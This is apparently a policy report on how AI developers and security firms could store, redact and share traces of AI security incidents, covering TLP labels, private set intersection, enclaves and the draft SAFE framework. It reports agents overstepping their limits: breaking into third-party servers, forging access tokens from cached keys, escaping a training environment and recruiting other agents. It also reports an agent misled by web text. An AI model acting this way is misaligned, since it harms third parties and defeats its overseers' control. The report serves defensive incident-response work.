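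Attackers would have good reason to break into any of these stores, because traces can contain working exploits, valid passwords and descriptions of unfixed flaws. On 19 July, for example, agents regained access using material left in the cache of OpenAI's package server: an encrypted signing key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging access tokens. Anyone on the system could read the parts of the cache that held this material.

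The exchange would therefore need to remove or replace credentials before storing a trace, encrypt each member's data with a separate key, and require two people to approve any bulk download. It should also treat the models that read the traces as a risk, because traces can contain text written to persuade agents, including prompt injections and, in the Hugging Face case, appeals to join the group. METR worried that reading such material might make GPT-5.6 Sol more inclined to collude with other agents. A model that reads traces doesn't need internet access, passwords or the ability to change the records. If the exchange used a hosted model, it would also send the traces to that model's developer, which might be the company under investigation.

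### How long to keep them

Break-ins can stay hidden for months, so an exchange would want members to keep their traces for at least that long. Tiered storage makes this affordable by keeping recent traces on fast storage and moving older ones to cheaper storage, where retrieval may take hours. If a developer kept a month of increments at $20 per terabyte and the other eleven months at an assumed $2, storing a full year of the 30,000 daily runs would cost about $1,500 a month. Adding the screenshots would raise this to about $190,000, which might justify deleting most images early.

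By default, the main labs have kept customer data for much less than a year. In 2025 OpenAI's default for API customers was up to 30 days, about the same as the default Ezell and colleagues reported for Anthropic. Storing this text costs very little, so the limits are presumably meant to protect privacy.

Privacy is less of an obstacle to keeping records of a developer's own tests. When Anthropic searched its records in late July, it found a break-in from April because it still had the transcripts. These came from evaluation runs, which no customer had asked it to delete. Developers could keep test records for a year or more without breaking a promise to anyone. A rule requiring this would have covered the Hugging Face breach and the incidents at Irregular, but not GTG-1002, in which the attackers used ordinary accounts.

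Formal incident documents are kept longer than ordinary logs. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to keeping documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). An incident report may therefore outlast the logs it describes by almost five years.

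A legal hold, which suspends normal deletion because a lawsuit or investigation may need the data, can also save the logs if it comes in time. In May 2025 the court hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had deleted themselves. The order did not cover customers with zero-retention agreements, and the duty to keep new logs ended that September. A hold for a security incident could be far narrower. In the shop's case, it would need to cover one account's requests between 01:50 and 02:52, perhaps with a few days on either side to look for earlier attempts.

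A hold can't recover data that the developer never stored. For customers with zero-retention agreements, the developer could keep a hash of each request with its identifier, the time and the model version. At 200 bytes per request, this would take 60 GB a day for the 30,000 runs. If the shop later produced its trace, the developer could confirm that the text matched what had passed through its service. It still couldn't search other customers' requests for the same behaviour, which is the most useful thing a developer could add. It could run an automatic check on each request before discarding the text and keep only the result, but this would find only behaviour it had thought to look for at the time. Even the hashes and times might count as customer data under some contracts, so the developer would need the customer's agreement first.

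Promises to delete data also have to cover copies. If the shop sends the exchange a trace containing a customer's details and the customer later asks for their deletion, the exchange must find every member that received them. Encrypting each trace with its own key makes deletion easier, because destroying the key leaves all encrypted copies unreadable, including backups. Destroying the key doesn't affect copies that a member has already decrypted and saved.

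## Removing secrets and controlling access

Deleting a trace is hard once several companies have copies, so it is safer to send them less. The online shop's trace contains data that most companies don't need in order to learn from the incident: a working password, the names of the payment processor's servers, and whatever the agent's 212 requests returned, which could include card details from merchants with no connection to the shop.

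### What a raw trace exposes

| What the trace contains | Who it could harm | What redaction removes | What can stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Customers and employees whose details the agent read | Names, contact details, message text | The kind of record and how many |
| Customer code | The deployer, because rivals or attackers could study it | The code itself | The type of mistake in it |
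| Live credentials | The account's owner and anyone whose data the account opens | The password or token | A label such as "CRED-1" |
| System prompts | The deployer, whose product may depend on the wording | Business details | The sentences that set the agent's limits |
| Details of safeguards | The developer and everyone who relies on its model | Filter settings and the wording that got past them | Whether a safeguard reacted |
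| Unpatched flaws in a third party's software | Everyone who runs that software | The product's name and the steps to exploit the flaw | A note that its maker knows |
| A usable account of an attack | Future victims | Working code and exact commands | The goal of each step |

Some recipients need the details that redaction removes. The maker of flawed software needs the full steps of an attack to fix the flaw, and other developers may need the wording that got past a safeguard. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, its members have exchanged repositories of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and the Forum plans to share some material only privately because it is too sensitive to publish.

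Software can do much of the redaction. IT Brief UK mentions NeMo Anonymizer among the tools that Nvidia has promoted alongside its work with the alliance behind SAFE. But a redacted trace still needs protection, because software can miss secrets. A tool that finds 98 percent of secrets will remove all of them from a trace containing 100 only about 13 percent of the time. A tool that searches plain text will also miss a password inside a compressed file, and OpenAI's agents compressed most of theirs.

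Redaction also interferes with integrity hashing, because removing a password from a record changes the record's hash. The harness can avoid this by hashing each field separately, together with a random number, then hashing the list of results. The shop can later replace the password with its field hash, and the exchange can still check that the rest of the record is unaltered. The random number stops a reader from finding the password by hashing likely guesses and comparing the results.

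### Labels for different readers

Security teams often mark sensitive information with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which a British government centre created in 1999, according to SecurityWeek. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, released the current version in August 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one with a stricter variant.

| Label | Who may see the information |
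|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organization's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The shop could release its incident in three versions.

| Reader | Label | Text |
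|---|---|---|
| The payment processor | TLP:AMBER+STRICT, with permission to inform its security vendor | "Our agent logged in to your servers as merchant 8841 at 02:19 universal time on 3 March and sent 212 requests to six servers by 02:52. It found the password in an old file on our website. Please cancel the password. We attach the requests, the responses and the cloud address." |
| Vetted members of an exchange | TLP:AMBER | "An agent testing a website found an old password, read another company's page inviting customers to test their connection, and logged in to that company's servers. Its instructions did not mention other companies, and its network allowed any connection. We attach the model version, a detection rule and a test with invented data." |
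| The public | TLP:CLEAR | "During a security test, an AI agent used a password it had found to enter another company's servers. Restrict such agents to the systems they may test, and delete old password files." |

TLP:RED would be a poor choice for the processor because the person who read the message could not pass it to the colleague who cancels passwords. TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows that but does not allow sharing outside the organization, so the shop adds permission to share the message with the processor's security vendor.

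The difference between the two AMBER labels matters a great deal when the recipient is a security vendor, because FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organization. CrowdStrike could therefore share a report marked AMBER with any customers that need it, but could not use one marked AMBER+STRICT to warn any of them.

A label doesn't encrypt a report, and FIRST lets the designers of automated exchanges decide how to use labels in them. A label limits who may see a report but not what they may do with it. The Frontier Model Forum's member agreement does restrict use, allowing members to use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes. These include detecting threats, evaluating models and generating synthetic training data to fix a known safety gap. Without such a limit, a developer could use a rival's trace to train an agent that is better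 at breaking into servers.

### Comparing lists without revealing them

Sometimes two companies only need to know whether their findings match. Suppose the payment processor suspects that someone is misusing three merchant logins, and the developer has found three logins in suspicious agent sessions. The processor does not want to reveal which merchants it is investigating, and the developer does not want to reveal its customers' accounts.

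The easiest method is to share hashes. Both companies write their entries in the same format, apply the same hash function, exchange the results and look for matches. But anyone can hash guesses. There are only 10,000 possible four-digit merchant logins, so the developer could hash them all and read the processor's whole list. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, which take just over four seconds to hash at a billion hashes per second. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), a paper about Australian statistics, makes the same point about surnames. Australia has fewer than 400,000 of them, and hashing them all takes seconds. Long random access tokens are much safer because nobody can try all the possibilities.

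Mixing a secret key into the hash keeps outsiders from testing guesses against it, but doesn't stop members who know the key. *Practical Hash-based Anonymity for MAC Addresses* (2020) describes another option, used for checking stolen passwords, in which the sender shares only the beginning of a hash. The other side returns every entry whose hash begins the same way, and the sender looks for a match on its own computer. If the sender reveals 20 bits of the hash of an IPv4 address, about 4,100 possible addresses remain. This hides what the sender is looking up reasonably well, but it discloses part of the other side's list.

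Private set intersection avoids both problems. It lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without seeing the rest. One version works like this:

1. Both parties use a public hash function to turn each entry into a number.
2. Each party raises its numbers to the power of a secret key, keeps the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number, and sends the results to the other.
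3. Each party does the same to the numbers it has received, using its own key, and returns them in the same order.
4. Equal results mean equal entries, because it doesn't matter which key comes first: (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ.

Here is a small example with the prime number 101. The processor's key is 3 and the developer's is 7.

| List | Entry | Number | After the owner's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
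| Processor | Merchant 2093 | 12 | 11 | 29 |
| Processor | Merchant 8841 | 37 | 52 | **81** |
| Processor | Merchant 6610 | 45 | 23 | 4 |
| Developer | Merchant 8841 | 37 | 58 | **81** |
| Developer | Merchant 3377 | 71 | 54 | 5 |
| Developer | Merchant 9052 | 90 | 72 | 53 |

Both companies learn that merchant 8841 is on both lists, and each learns the length of the other's list. With a prime this small, either could work out the other's key by trial and error, so real systems use far larger numbers.

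Private set intersection is rarely too slow for two parties with lists of ordinary size. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2024) describes two-party methods as only slightly slower than exchanging plain hashes. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) discusses using the technique to protect users' address books when they look for contacts on messaging services, but describes it as hard to deploy at the necessary size. Incident lists are usually much shorter than the very large directories these services use.

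A dishonest party can still submit guesses. If the developer put all 10,000 possible logins on its list, it would learn every login the processor suspected. A list that long would reveal the guessing, but a shorter one might not. An exchange could limit the number of entries and require members to keep the log record that supports each one.

Comparing many lists is harder. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes a method that reveals an address only if it appears on at least a chosen number of lists. The members use a key that the exchange doesn't know to turn each address into a number, c. With a threshold of two, member 1 sends c and member 2 sends 2c. The exchange doubles member 1's number and subtracts member 2's. The result is zero if the two addresses are the same and a meaningless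 number otherwise. The exchange then tells those two members which of their entries matched, without learning the address. For higher thresholds, members send points on curves with more unknowns, so the exchange has to combine numbers from more members to find a match.

In a test on logs from a Canadian research and education network, the method compared lists of up to 144,045 addresses from each of 33 institutions in 170 seconds. The previous best method would have needed several days. Members of the Canadian programme currently send in their logs unencrypted, and the programme flags outside addresses that contact several institutions within a set time. This rule catches 95 percent of attacks on multiple institutions. That figure doesn't measure how many harmless addresses the rule also flags, and an AI exchange could expect many from shared cloud addresses. Arpaci and colleagues assume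 that participants follow the procedure honestly, and this simpler version fails if a member secretly gives the exchange the key.

### Paraphrases and protected analysis

All these methods match only identical entries, so they are nearly useless for prompts. "Merchants are welcome to test at any time" and "Feel free to test whenever you like" could mislead an agent in the same way, but their hashes are unrelated. An attacker can reword a prompt injection for every target with almost no effort. Software has to process the contents of two prompts to detect that they mean the same thing, so the companies need somewhere to run it without giving each other the text.

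They could use an enclave, a part of a computer's memory that the chip protects even from the machine's owner. The process has several steps:

1. The companies agree on a program, such as one that compares descriptions of incidents and lists pairs that seem alike, and inspect its code.
2. The chip loads the program into the enclave and signs a statement containing the program's hash.
3. Each company checks the statement, then encrypts its traces so that only this program can read them.
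4. The program compares the traces, outputs the agreed result and erases its working data.

The main weakness is the program's output, which can leak secrets. If the program uses a language model to write free-form summaries, a summary could contain a password, and text hidden in a trace could cause the model to include one. A list of incident numbers and similarity scores leaks much less. Researchers have also found ways to extract data from enclaves by observing a chip's timing or power use, so the hardware reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it. The experts in the survey by Gekker and colleagues ranked such hardware fourth in importance for AI security, though they were ranking it for protecting model weights, code and data in general.

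A clean room applies the same idea to people: investigators work with the raw records in a controlled environment, and a reviewer checks what they take out. METR's visit to OpenAI came close to this arrangement. A clean room suits the search for causes because investigators can ask new questions as they go. But if the company under investigation does the reviewing, it can remove embarrassing facts along with real secrets. An exchange could use a neutral reviewer and record every deletion and the reason for it.

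### Hash sharing between online platforms

Online platforms already share hashes on a large scale. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist images, videos and documents. A member that finds such an item adds its hash, and other members can then search their own platforms for it and decide for themselves what to do about a match. Early on, GIFCT had 13 companies and more than 200,000 hashes, according to an account in Just Security. By the end of 2024, it had 33 members and about 2.3 million hashes, representing some 408,000 distinct items (GIFCT, 2025). Anthropic joined in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

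These figures show that competitors can run such a system for years, but not how much extremist content it stopped or how often it caught innocent posts. Quality control also looks weak. Members had recorded agreement or disagreement with only about 2 percent of the hashes, and a member may no longer have the original needed to check a disputed one. By contrast, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which maintains a hash list for child sexual abuse material, has a person grade every item. IWF's *All-time hash data* reports assessments of 514,831 images and videos in 2025. AI incident indicators would be worth reviewing the same way, because a mistaken entry could lead security products to block an honest company such as the shop.

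Critics of GIFCT worry about who controls its database. In a letter published by CDT (2020), civil society groups objected to the database's growing scope, the lack of transparency, and the risk that governments would use their advisory role to censor lawful speech. The digital rights group EFF was concerned that evidence of war crimes would be lost. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) reports similar concerns about mistaken matches and the difficulty of appealing, and adds that small platforms may lack the staff to check what they receive. These risks increase as platforms start to share usernames and web addresses, which an AI exchange would also share. But one participant in the Global Network Initiative discussion thought that not using such tools probably carried larger human rights risks. Safeguards suggested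 there included blocking bulk downloads, having people review high-risk entries, and giving users a way to challenge mistakes.

Image databases often use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone crops or recolours a picture. This solves the image version of the paraphrase problem, but the hashes can reveal what the picture shows. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 1,000 photographs of celebrities and their hashes. After about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015, it could turn new hashes into approximate faces with recognizable hair and features. The attack worked on all four hash functions they tried. Numerical codes that capture the meaning of a prompt probably have a similar weakness, since a code that reliably matches paraphrases must retain much of the prompt's content.

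### What redaction costs

Cautious redaction of the Hugging Face breach reports would have removed the credentials, server name and account name that linked the breach to OpenAI. Each company would have received a report about an unnamed agent using unnamed accounts. Replacing each value with a consistent label would have kept the sequence of events readable, but the companies could not have matched "ACCOUNT-1" in one report to the same account in another. It would have been better to remove the values from the written reports and compare them separately through private set intersection.

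Redaction can also make a warning useless for testing. If the shop removed the help page's wording, other companies could not find out whether their own agents would misread it. The shop could replace the processor's name and keep the rest of the sentence, as long as it checked that an agent still reacted to the edited version the same way.

Hiding who sent a report is harder still, because there are so few frontier developers. The Frontier Model Forum's pilot had six companies, so a recipient of an anonymous report can rule itself out and is left with five. If the report mentions an outside tester and an unreleased model, perhaps two remain. The trace may then identify the sender, because developers use different formats for tool calls and their models behave in recognizable ways. A neutral summary would hide these clues but also drop the exact text that other developers need.

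An exchange could wait until two developers had reported the same problem and then describe it without naming either. In July 2026, this rule would have delayed a warning to Irregular's other customers by at least five days, the time between Anthropic's discovery of its incidents and Irregular's message to OpenAI about a similar incident.

The Linux Foundation describes SAFE's reporting as confidential and cites NASA's reporting system for aviation safety as an example. That system receives reports from very many pilots and other aviation workers, so removing a name protects the reporter's identity much better there than it would among six companies. An AI exchange can credibly promise not to publish a developer's name, but it should not guarantee that other members won't guess it.

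### Personal data in the EU and the United States

Data-protection law may still cover a trace after names are removed. As Arpaci and colleagues note, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy law both cover network addresses, and the exceptions for cybersecurity apply only where sharing is strictly necessary. The GDPR treats network security as a legitimate interest that can justify processing personal data, as long as the processing is necessary and proportionate. The shop would have a strong case for sending the merchant login to the processor, which must cancel it, but a weak one for sending it to every member of an exchange. Sending personal data from the EU to members in the United States also requires a legal basis for the transfer.

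Whether coded data count as personal can depend on who receives them. National Law Review describes a case in which an EU body replaced the names of shareholders and creditors with codes before sharing their data with an assessor. An EU court held that the data could be anonymous for a recipient with no means of identifying the people. On appeal in September 2025, the Court of Justice agreed that the recipient's ability to identify people matters, but held that the body collecting the data must still tell those people who may receive their data. So a company might have to mention an exchange in its privacy notice even if the exchange couldn't identify anyone. Plain hashes of network addresses probably wouldn't qualify as anonymous anyway, because a recipient can quickly reverse them.

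The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead people about their data. In *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (July 2024), the FTC warned that hashes "can still be used to identify users" (quoted in DLA Piper's *FTC reiterates that hashed and pseudonymized data is still identifiable data*, 2024). A developer that told customers it shared only anonymous data, and then sent hashed account names to an exchange, could therefore face FTC action even if the sharing itself was lawful.

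The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress passed in 2015 as a temporary law, is more specific. Before sharing a threat indicator under the Act, a company must remove any information it knows to be personal and not directly related to the threat. The shop would have to remove cardholders' details from the server responses, but not the login the agent used. The EU's test is stricter, because even information about the threat must be necessary for the particular recipient. Better technology may make that test harder to pass. A company could struggle to argue that it needed to send 144,000 network addresses in plain text when a calculation taking under three minutes would have revealed only the relevant ones.

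## The exchanges that exist and those proposed

Someone has to compare the lists, store the summaries and phone the company whose servers an agent has entered. As of the end of 2026, no organization seems to do this for frontier developers and security vendors together. The main developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum and share information with one another. Several large security vendors back SAFE, but it is still a draft, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not joined the alliance that proposed it.

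### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Taking part is voluntary. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives examples of the three categories of information the agreement covers.

| Category | The Forum's examples | An event that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning | Someone finds wording that switches off a model's refusals |
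| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, cyber-threat indicators | Someone tries to steal a model's weights |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; model autonomy | A model breaks into a test network without human help |

These categories suit attacks on models better than attacks by models. The Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorized access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Models carried out the Hugging Face breach, so the server name and account name that identified OpenAI would not strictly count as threat information. OpenAI could still have reported the breach as a capability of concern. This mismatch probably matters little between companies that want to share, but it could give a reluctant company an excuse not to share.

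In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged information under the agreement, including security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. It had written protocols for each category, and it says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test datasets on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could help with either legitimate research or an attack. In the update, the Forum doesn't say how many items the members exchanged, how quickly they did so, or whether any of this stopped an attack.

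The events of July 2026 give a rough idea of how well the agreement works under pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all taken part in the Forum's pilot, and all four turned out to have had incidents. Anthropic knew about its own by 24 July. If it had told the other three that day, they could have searched their records over the weekend. But OpenAI learned of its incident from Irregular five days later, and Meta and Google confirmed theirs later still. The members' exchanges are confidential, so an earlier warning may have gone out without anyone acting on it. Either way, there is little evidence in these dates that the agreement helped.

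No company takes part in this arrangement as a security vendor. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and to build further channels with governments and others as needed. A vendor such as CrowdStrike would have to wait for one of those further channels. Microsoft and Google take part and also sell security products. Their staff could perhaps use a shared indicator to protect their own networks, but adding it to a product that thousands of customers run would pass it to outsiders. An agreement that included vendors would need to allow this explicitly, as TLP:AMBER allows recipients to share information with their clients.

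### What SAFE would require members to report

The Open Secure AI Alliance published the SAFE draft on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The alliance was a week old at the time. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance launched with roughly two dozen members, and that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting.

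SAFE would admit a wider range of organizations than the Forum does. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists model developers, companies that deploy AI, their customers, independent researchers, critical infrastructure operators, government and standards bodies, and providers of evaluation, hosting, cloud services and tools. A testing company such as Irregular could therefore join in its own right, which would have been useful in July.

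According to Axios, a member would have to report three kinds of event: an AI system enters or exploits a third party's system without permission, it breaches confidential information, or it goes on probing a live target once its operator has begun to suspect that nobody authorized this. The duty would extend to some near misses. The draft says that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that a member must report an incident even if the AI system believed its target was simulated.

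This rule would make all three of Anthropic's incidents reportable, including the one in which the model stopped after deciding that its target was real. Companies could also report an incident before establishing what their agents were trying to do. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive differed from METR's, and METR needed more than a thousand transcripts to reach its explanation. If reporting had depended on intent, OpenAI could have spent weeks deciding whether it had anything to report.

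The triggers are narrower than this report's definition of an AI security incident. The table applies Axios's summary of them to real and invented cases from earlier sections.

| Event | Would a member have to report it? |
|---|---|
| The online shop's agent logs in to the payment processor | Yes, as unauthorized access to a third party |
| The processor's servers reject the login | Only if it is one of the near misses that SAFE covers |
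| OpenAI's agents use exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents take control of OpenAI's own package server | Not as access to a third party, but perhaps as a near miss |
| Spies direct Claude Code against about thirty organizations | Yes, where Claude got in |
| A thief has a chatbot write a password-stealing program, then runs it himself | Apparently not, because the AI system doesn't enter anything |
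| A contractor poisons the data that trains a bank's fraud detector | Apparently not |

Leaving out the thief's program matters little, because security vendors can already exchange its file hash through ordinary threat intelligence channels. Missing the package server takeover would be more worrying, because it was one of the clearest signs of what the agents could do. OpenAI's responders found it on 5 July, six days before the agents entered Hugging Face. SAFE would have received a report of it only if its definition of a near miss covered a developer's internal systems.

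Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable part of SAFE. He told Infosecurity Magazine that breaches make headlines but nobody publishes it when an agent probes a boundary and fails. But a broad definition of a near miss would produce a lot of reports. If each of 120 members sent two a month and each took half a day to read for the first time, SAFE would need about six full-time staff just for those first readings. It may be better for SAFE to ask for a few specific kinds of near miss, such as an agent using a credential that nobody gave it, and let members decide whether to report others.

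Under the trigger for continued probing, an operator that watches its agents closely will become suspicious early and have to report the probing, while one that never monitors them has nothing to report until an agent gets in. SAFE could reduce this unfairness by setting a minimum standard for monitoring, although small deployers might find the standard expensive to meet.

### SAFE's deadlines

Axios reports most of the timetable, and Cybersecurity Dive adds that members would have 72 hours to notify customers of a "credible" data exposure. Suppose the shop and the processor were both members and the login happened on Tuesday 3 March 2026. The timetable would start when the engineer read the alert at 08:40 that morning.

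| Deadline | What the member does | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organizations | The shop calls the processor on 3 March |
| 72 hours after a credible exposure | Notifies customers | If the processor finds on 4 March that the agent received card details, it tells the merchants by 7 March |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report | The shop reports by Monday 9 March |
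| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | By 2 April |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs | By 1 June |

These deadlines only make sense if they run from the discovery of a breach. The earliest of Anthropic's breaches happened in April, and Anthropic found it in July. If the deadlines ran from the breach, the first report would have been due before Anthropic knew about it.

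A deadline of four business days is slow for an attack in progress. The agents entered Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July and left on Monday 13 July. Even if Hugging Face had noticed them on the first day, its report to SAFE would not have been due until Thursday 16 July, the day it published its disclosure anyway. Anthropic identified its incidents by Friday 24 July, so its report would have been due on 30 July, a day after Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident.

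The duty to notify affected organizations as soon as possible is meant for urgent cases, but a member can notify only the organizations it knows were affected. In late July the organizations that most needed Anthropic's warning were Irregular's other customers and the UK AI Security Institute, but Anthropic had no evidence that its incidents had affected any of them. A short alert within 24 hours, giving only the indicators and the suspected type of failure, would suit them better. The fuller report could still follow on the fourth business day. Some alerts would be wrong, so members would need to treat an alert as a reason to search their logs, not as a finding.

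The public report is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Almost every serious incident involves a lawyer or an open investigation, so a company that wanted to delay the report could usually cite one of these constraints. Members of the exchange would already have the confidential report, so a delay would harm them less than everyone else.

### From reports to guidance

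SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures and turn them into recommendations. Virtualization & Cloud Review says SAFE's reviewers would ask whether a partner that supplied cloud services, evaluations, data or tools had invalidated controls that the member relied on. This question is closely relevant to the Irregular incidents, since Anthropic believed that the test environments had no internet access. Because the reviewers would ask several members at once, they could find a common supplier even if it preferred not to discuss its clients.

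For AI systems that reach real targets by accident, the draft suggests these controls:

- block outgoing connections unless someone has approved them
- list the permitted targets
- have an independent party check that the environment is isolated
- monitor the agent's actions as they happen
- stop the agent automatically when its permitted scope is uncertain

The isolation check probably takes the least effort of these. Before a test begins, a small program inside the environment tries to load a page from the public internet. If the page loads, the test doesn't start. The check takes seconds and would have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests if the connection was open from the start of each run.

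Automatic stops are much harder to build because the software has to detect uncertainty. The shop's agent didn't appear uncertain, since it had read the help page and concluded that the processor's servers were in scope. A separate program could stop any agent whose stated reason for entering a system comes from a web page rather than from its operator, but that would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work, such as following the installation instructions for software.

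SAFE could test whether its advice works by counting how often members that adopted a control later reported the failure it was meant to prevent. Members that adopt controls may also monitor their agents more carefully and so report more incidents, which could make them look the least safe. To account for this, SAFE would need to know how many agents each member runs and what fraction of those agents' sessions the member reviews.

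### Who would control SAFE

Nvidia handed the SAFE alliance over to the Linux Foundation on 2 September 2026. The foundation says that no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings, and that the same processes should apply to open and proprietary AI systems.

This removes Nvidia from formal control but leaves it with a lot of influence. Nvidia founded the alliance and helped write the draft. As of December, it was expected to buy Hugging Face, another of the drafters, for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). CrowdStrike, a third drafter, belongs to Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, which develops open models. None of this shows that SAFE would treat anyone unfairly, but a developer of closed models could reasonably ask who would read the evidence it handed over about its worst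 failures.

Government agencies would attend SAFE as "non-controlling observers", which should reassure companies that fear regulators. It is unclear what happens when a government body runs the agents itself, as the UK AI Security Institute did in a July evaluation. If observers have no duty to report, SAFE could miss incidents like the ones in that evaluation.

The draft is modeled on NASA's reporting system for aviation, which Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who formerly worked at the UN Development Programme, has used. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* he recalls straying into controlled airspace after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction. He reported himself to NASA, which cannot punish pilots and has no commercial stake in the outcome. He thinks SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, because the companies that take part would also run it, and no international public institution has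 a role.

Accascina doesn't want governments to run the exchange or read confidential reports. He suggests that bodies such as the OECD help design the categories, data formats and tests, and distribute anonymized lessons to countries with few members. He wants this role settled before the pilot begins, when it would take a sentence or two in the draft. He cites the internet's naming system as a warning. The US government published its plan for private coordination in 1998, and international arguments about the system's legitimacy lasted until a transfer of oversight in 2016.

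He also demands that reports stay confidential while the lessons become public by default, with narrow and temporary exceptions. NASA does roughly this by opening its database and safety bulletins to every pilot. The case for publishing SAFE's detection rules seems strong, because companies outside the exchange run agents too. Reusable tests need more care. Attackers could also use a test that reliably gets an agent to break into a server, so SAFE might have to give some tests only to vetted developers.

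Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's post, pointed out a weakness in the comparison with aviation. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go off course without anyone reporting it, whereas outsiders mostly learn about AI incidents when a developer chooses to tell them. He mentions ROME, an Alibaba agent that escaped its training environment. A cloud firewall caught it, and the training team first assumed it was an ordinary security incident. They traced the activity to their own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps to their training records. His example also suggests that logs from cloud providers and security vendors could help detect incidents that developers don't report, since these companies monitor the networks that agents have to cross.

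### Where SAFE stood at the end of 2026

SAFE appears to have still been a draft in early December 2026. On 2 September, the Open Secure AI Alliance listed it as the current request for comments. The alliance kept growing. In October, GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced that the company had joined and planned to share practical work on securing agents, but it did not mention SAFE.

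The Linux Foundation (2026) opened its November newsletter with a list of the month's biggest announcements, which included a new project called Agent Name Service but not SAFE. Agent Name Service uses the internet's domain name system to verify and find AI agents, which could eventually help victims trace an honest company's agent. On 1 December, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it had developed with Microsoft and other alliance partners to measure and reduce a model's risks.

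The alliance's members have so far mostly exchanged software. SiliconANGLE mentions Palo Alto Networks' Agent Guard and Agent Watch, Amazon's Cedar (a language for writing access rules), and several tools from Microsoft. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* adds that Microsoft's tools can turn the findings from an incident into repeatable checks. All these tools would be useful to an exchange, but a company can publish a tool without revealing anything about its own failures. Sharing its own traces with an exchange is a much larger commitment, and membership of the alliance doesn't show that a company will do so.

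### An alliance without the main closed-model labs

In October 2026 Tech.eu reported that the alliance's list of members did not include Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, so they could connect the two groups. They couldn't simply forward what they learn, because the Forum's agreement limits how members use shared information.

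Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, defended the alliance at a conference in Prague that month. When a questioner suggested it might be only symbolic, he pointed to the number of participants and said its success depended on their collaboration. He accepted that some companies would ask whether sharing was in their interest. Asked about OpenAI, he said that several big companies had not signed up and that hundreds of others were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them.

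The queue shows demand for membership, but Weatherford didn't say that OpenAI was in it, so it doesn't explain OpenAI's absence. Tech.eu notes that OpenAI and Google signed the open letter that led to the alliance, so they don't seem to object to the alliance's support for open AI models in general. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited concern about the weaponization of open-weight models.

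The developers' absence would leave SAFE without much of the evidence that mattered in the summer of 2026, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google held the developers' records of those incidents. Hugging Face is the only party to the July breach that helped to draft SAFE. If SAFE had been running on 16 July and Hugging Face had given it the OpenAI server name, SAFE could have searched every member's records without finding the agents, because the matching records were at OpenAI.

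SAFE could partly fix this by asking non-members whether they recognize an indicator. Since there are only a few frontier developers, it could ask all of them within an hour. OpenAI would have had a good reason to answer, because the intruder had used its infrastructure. But SAFE could not make a non-member search carefully, keep its logs or report an incident that no victim had noticed. No victim had noticed the incidents that Anthropic found in April's test records.

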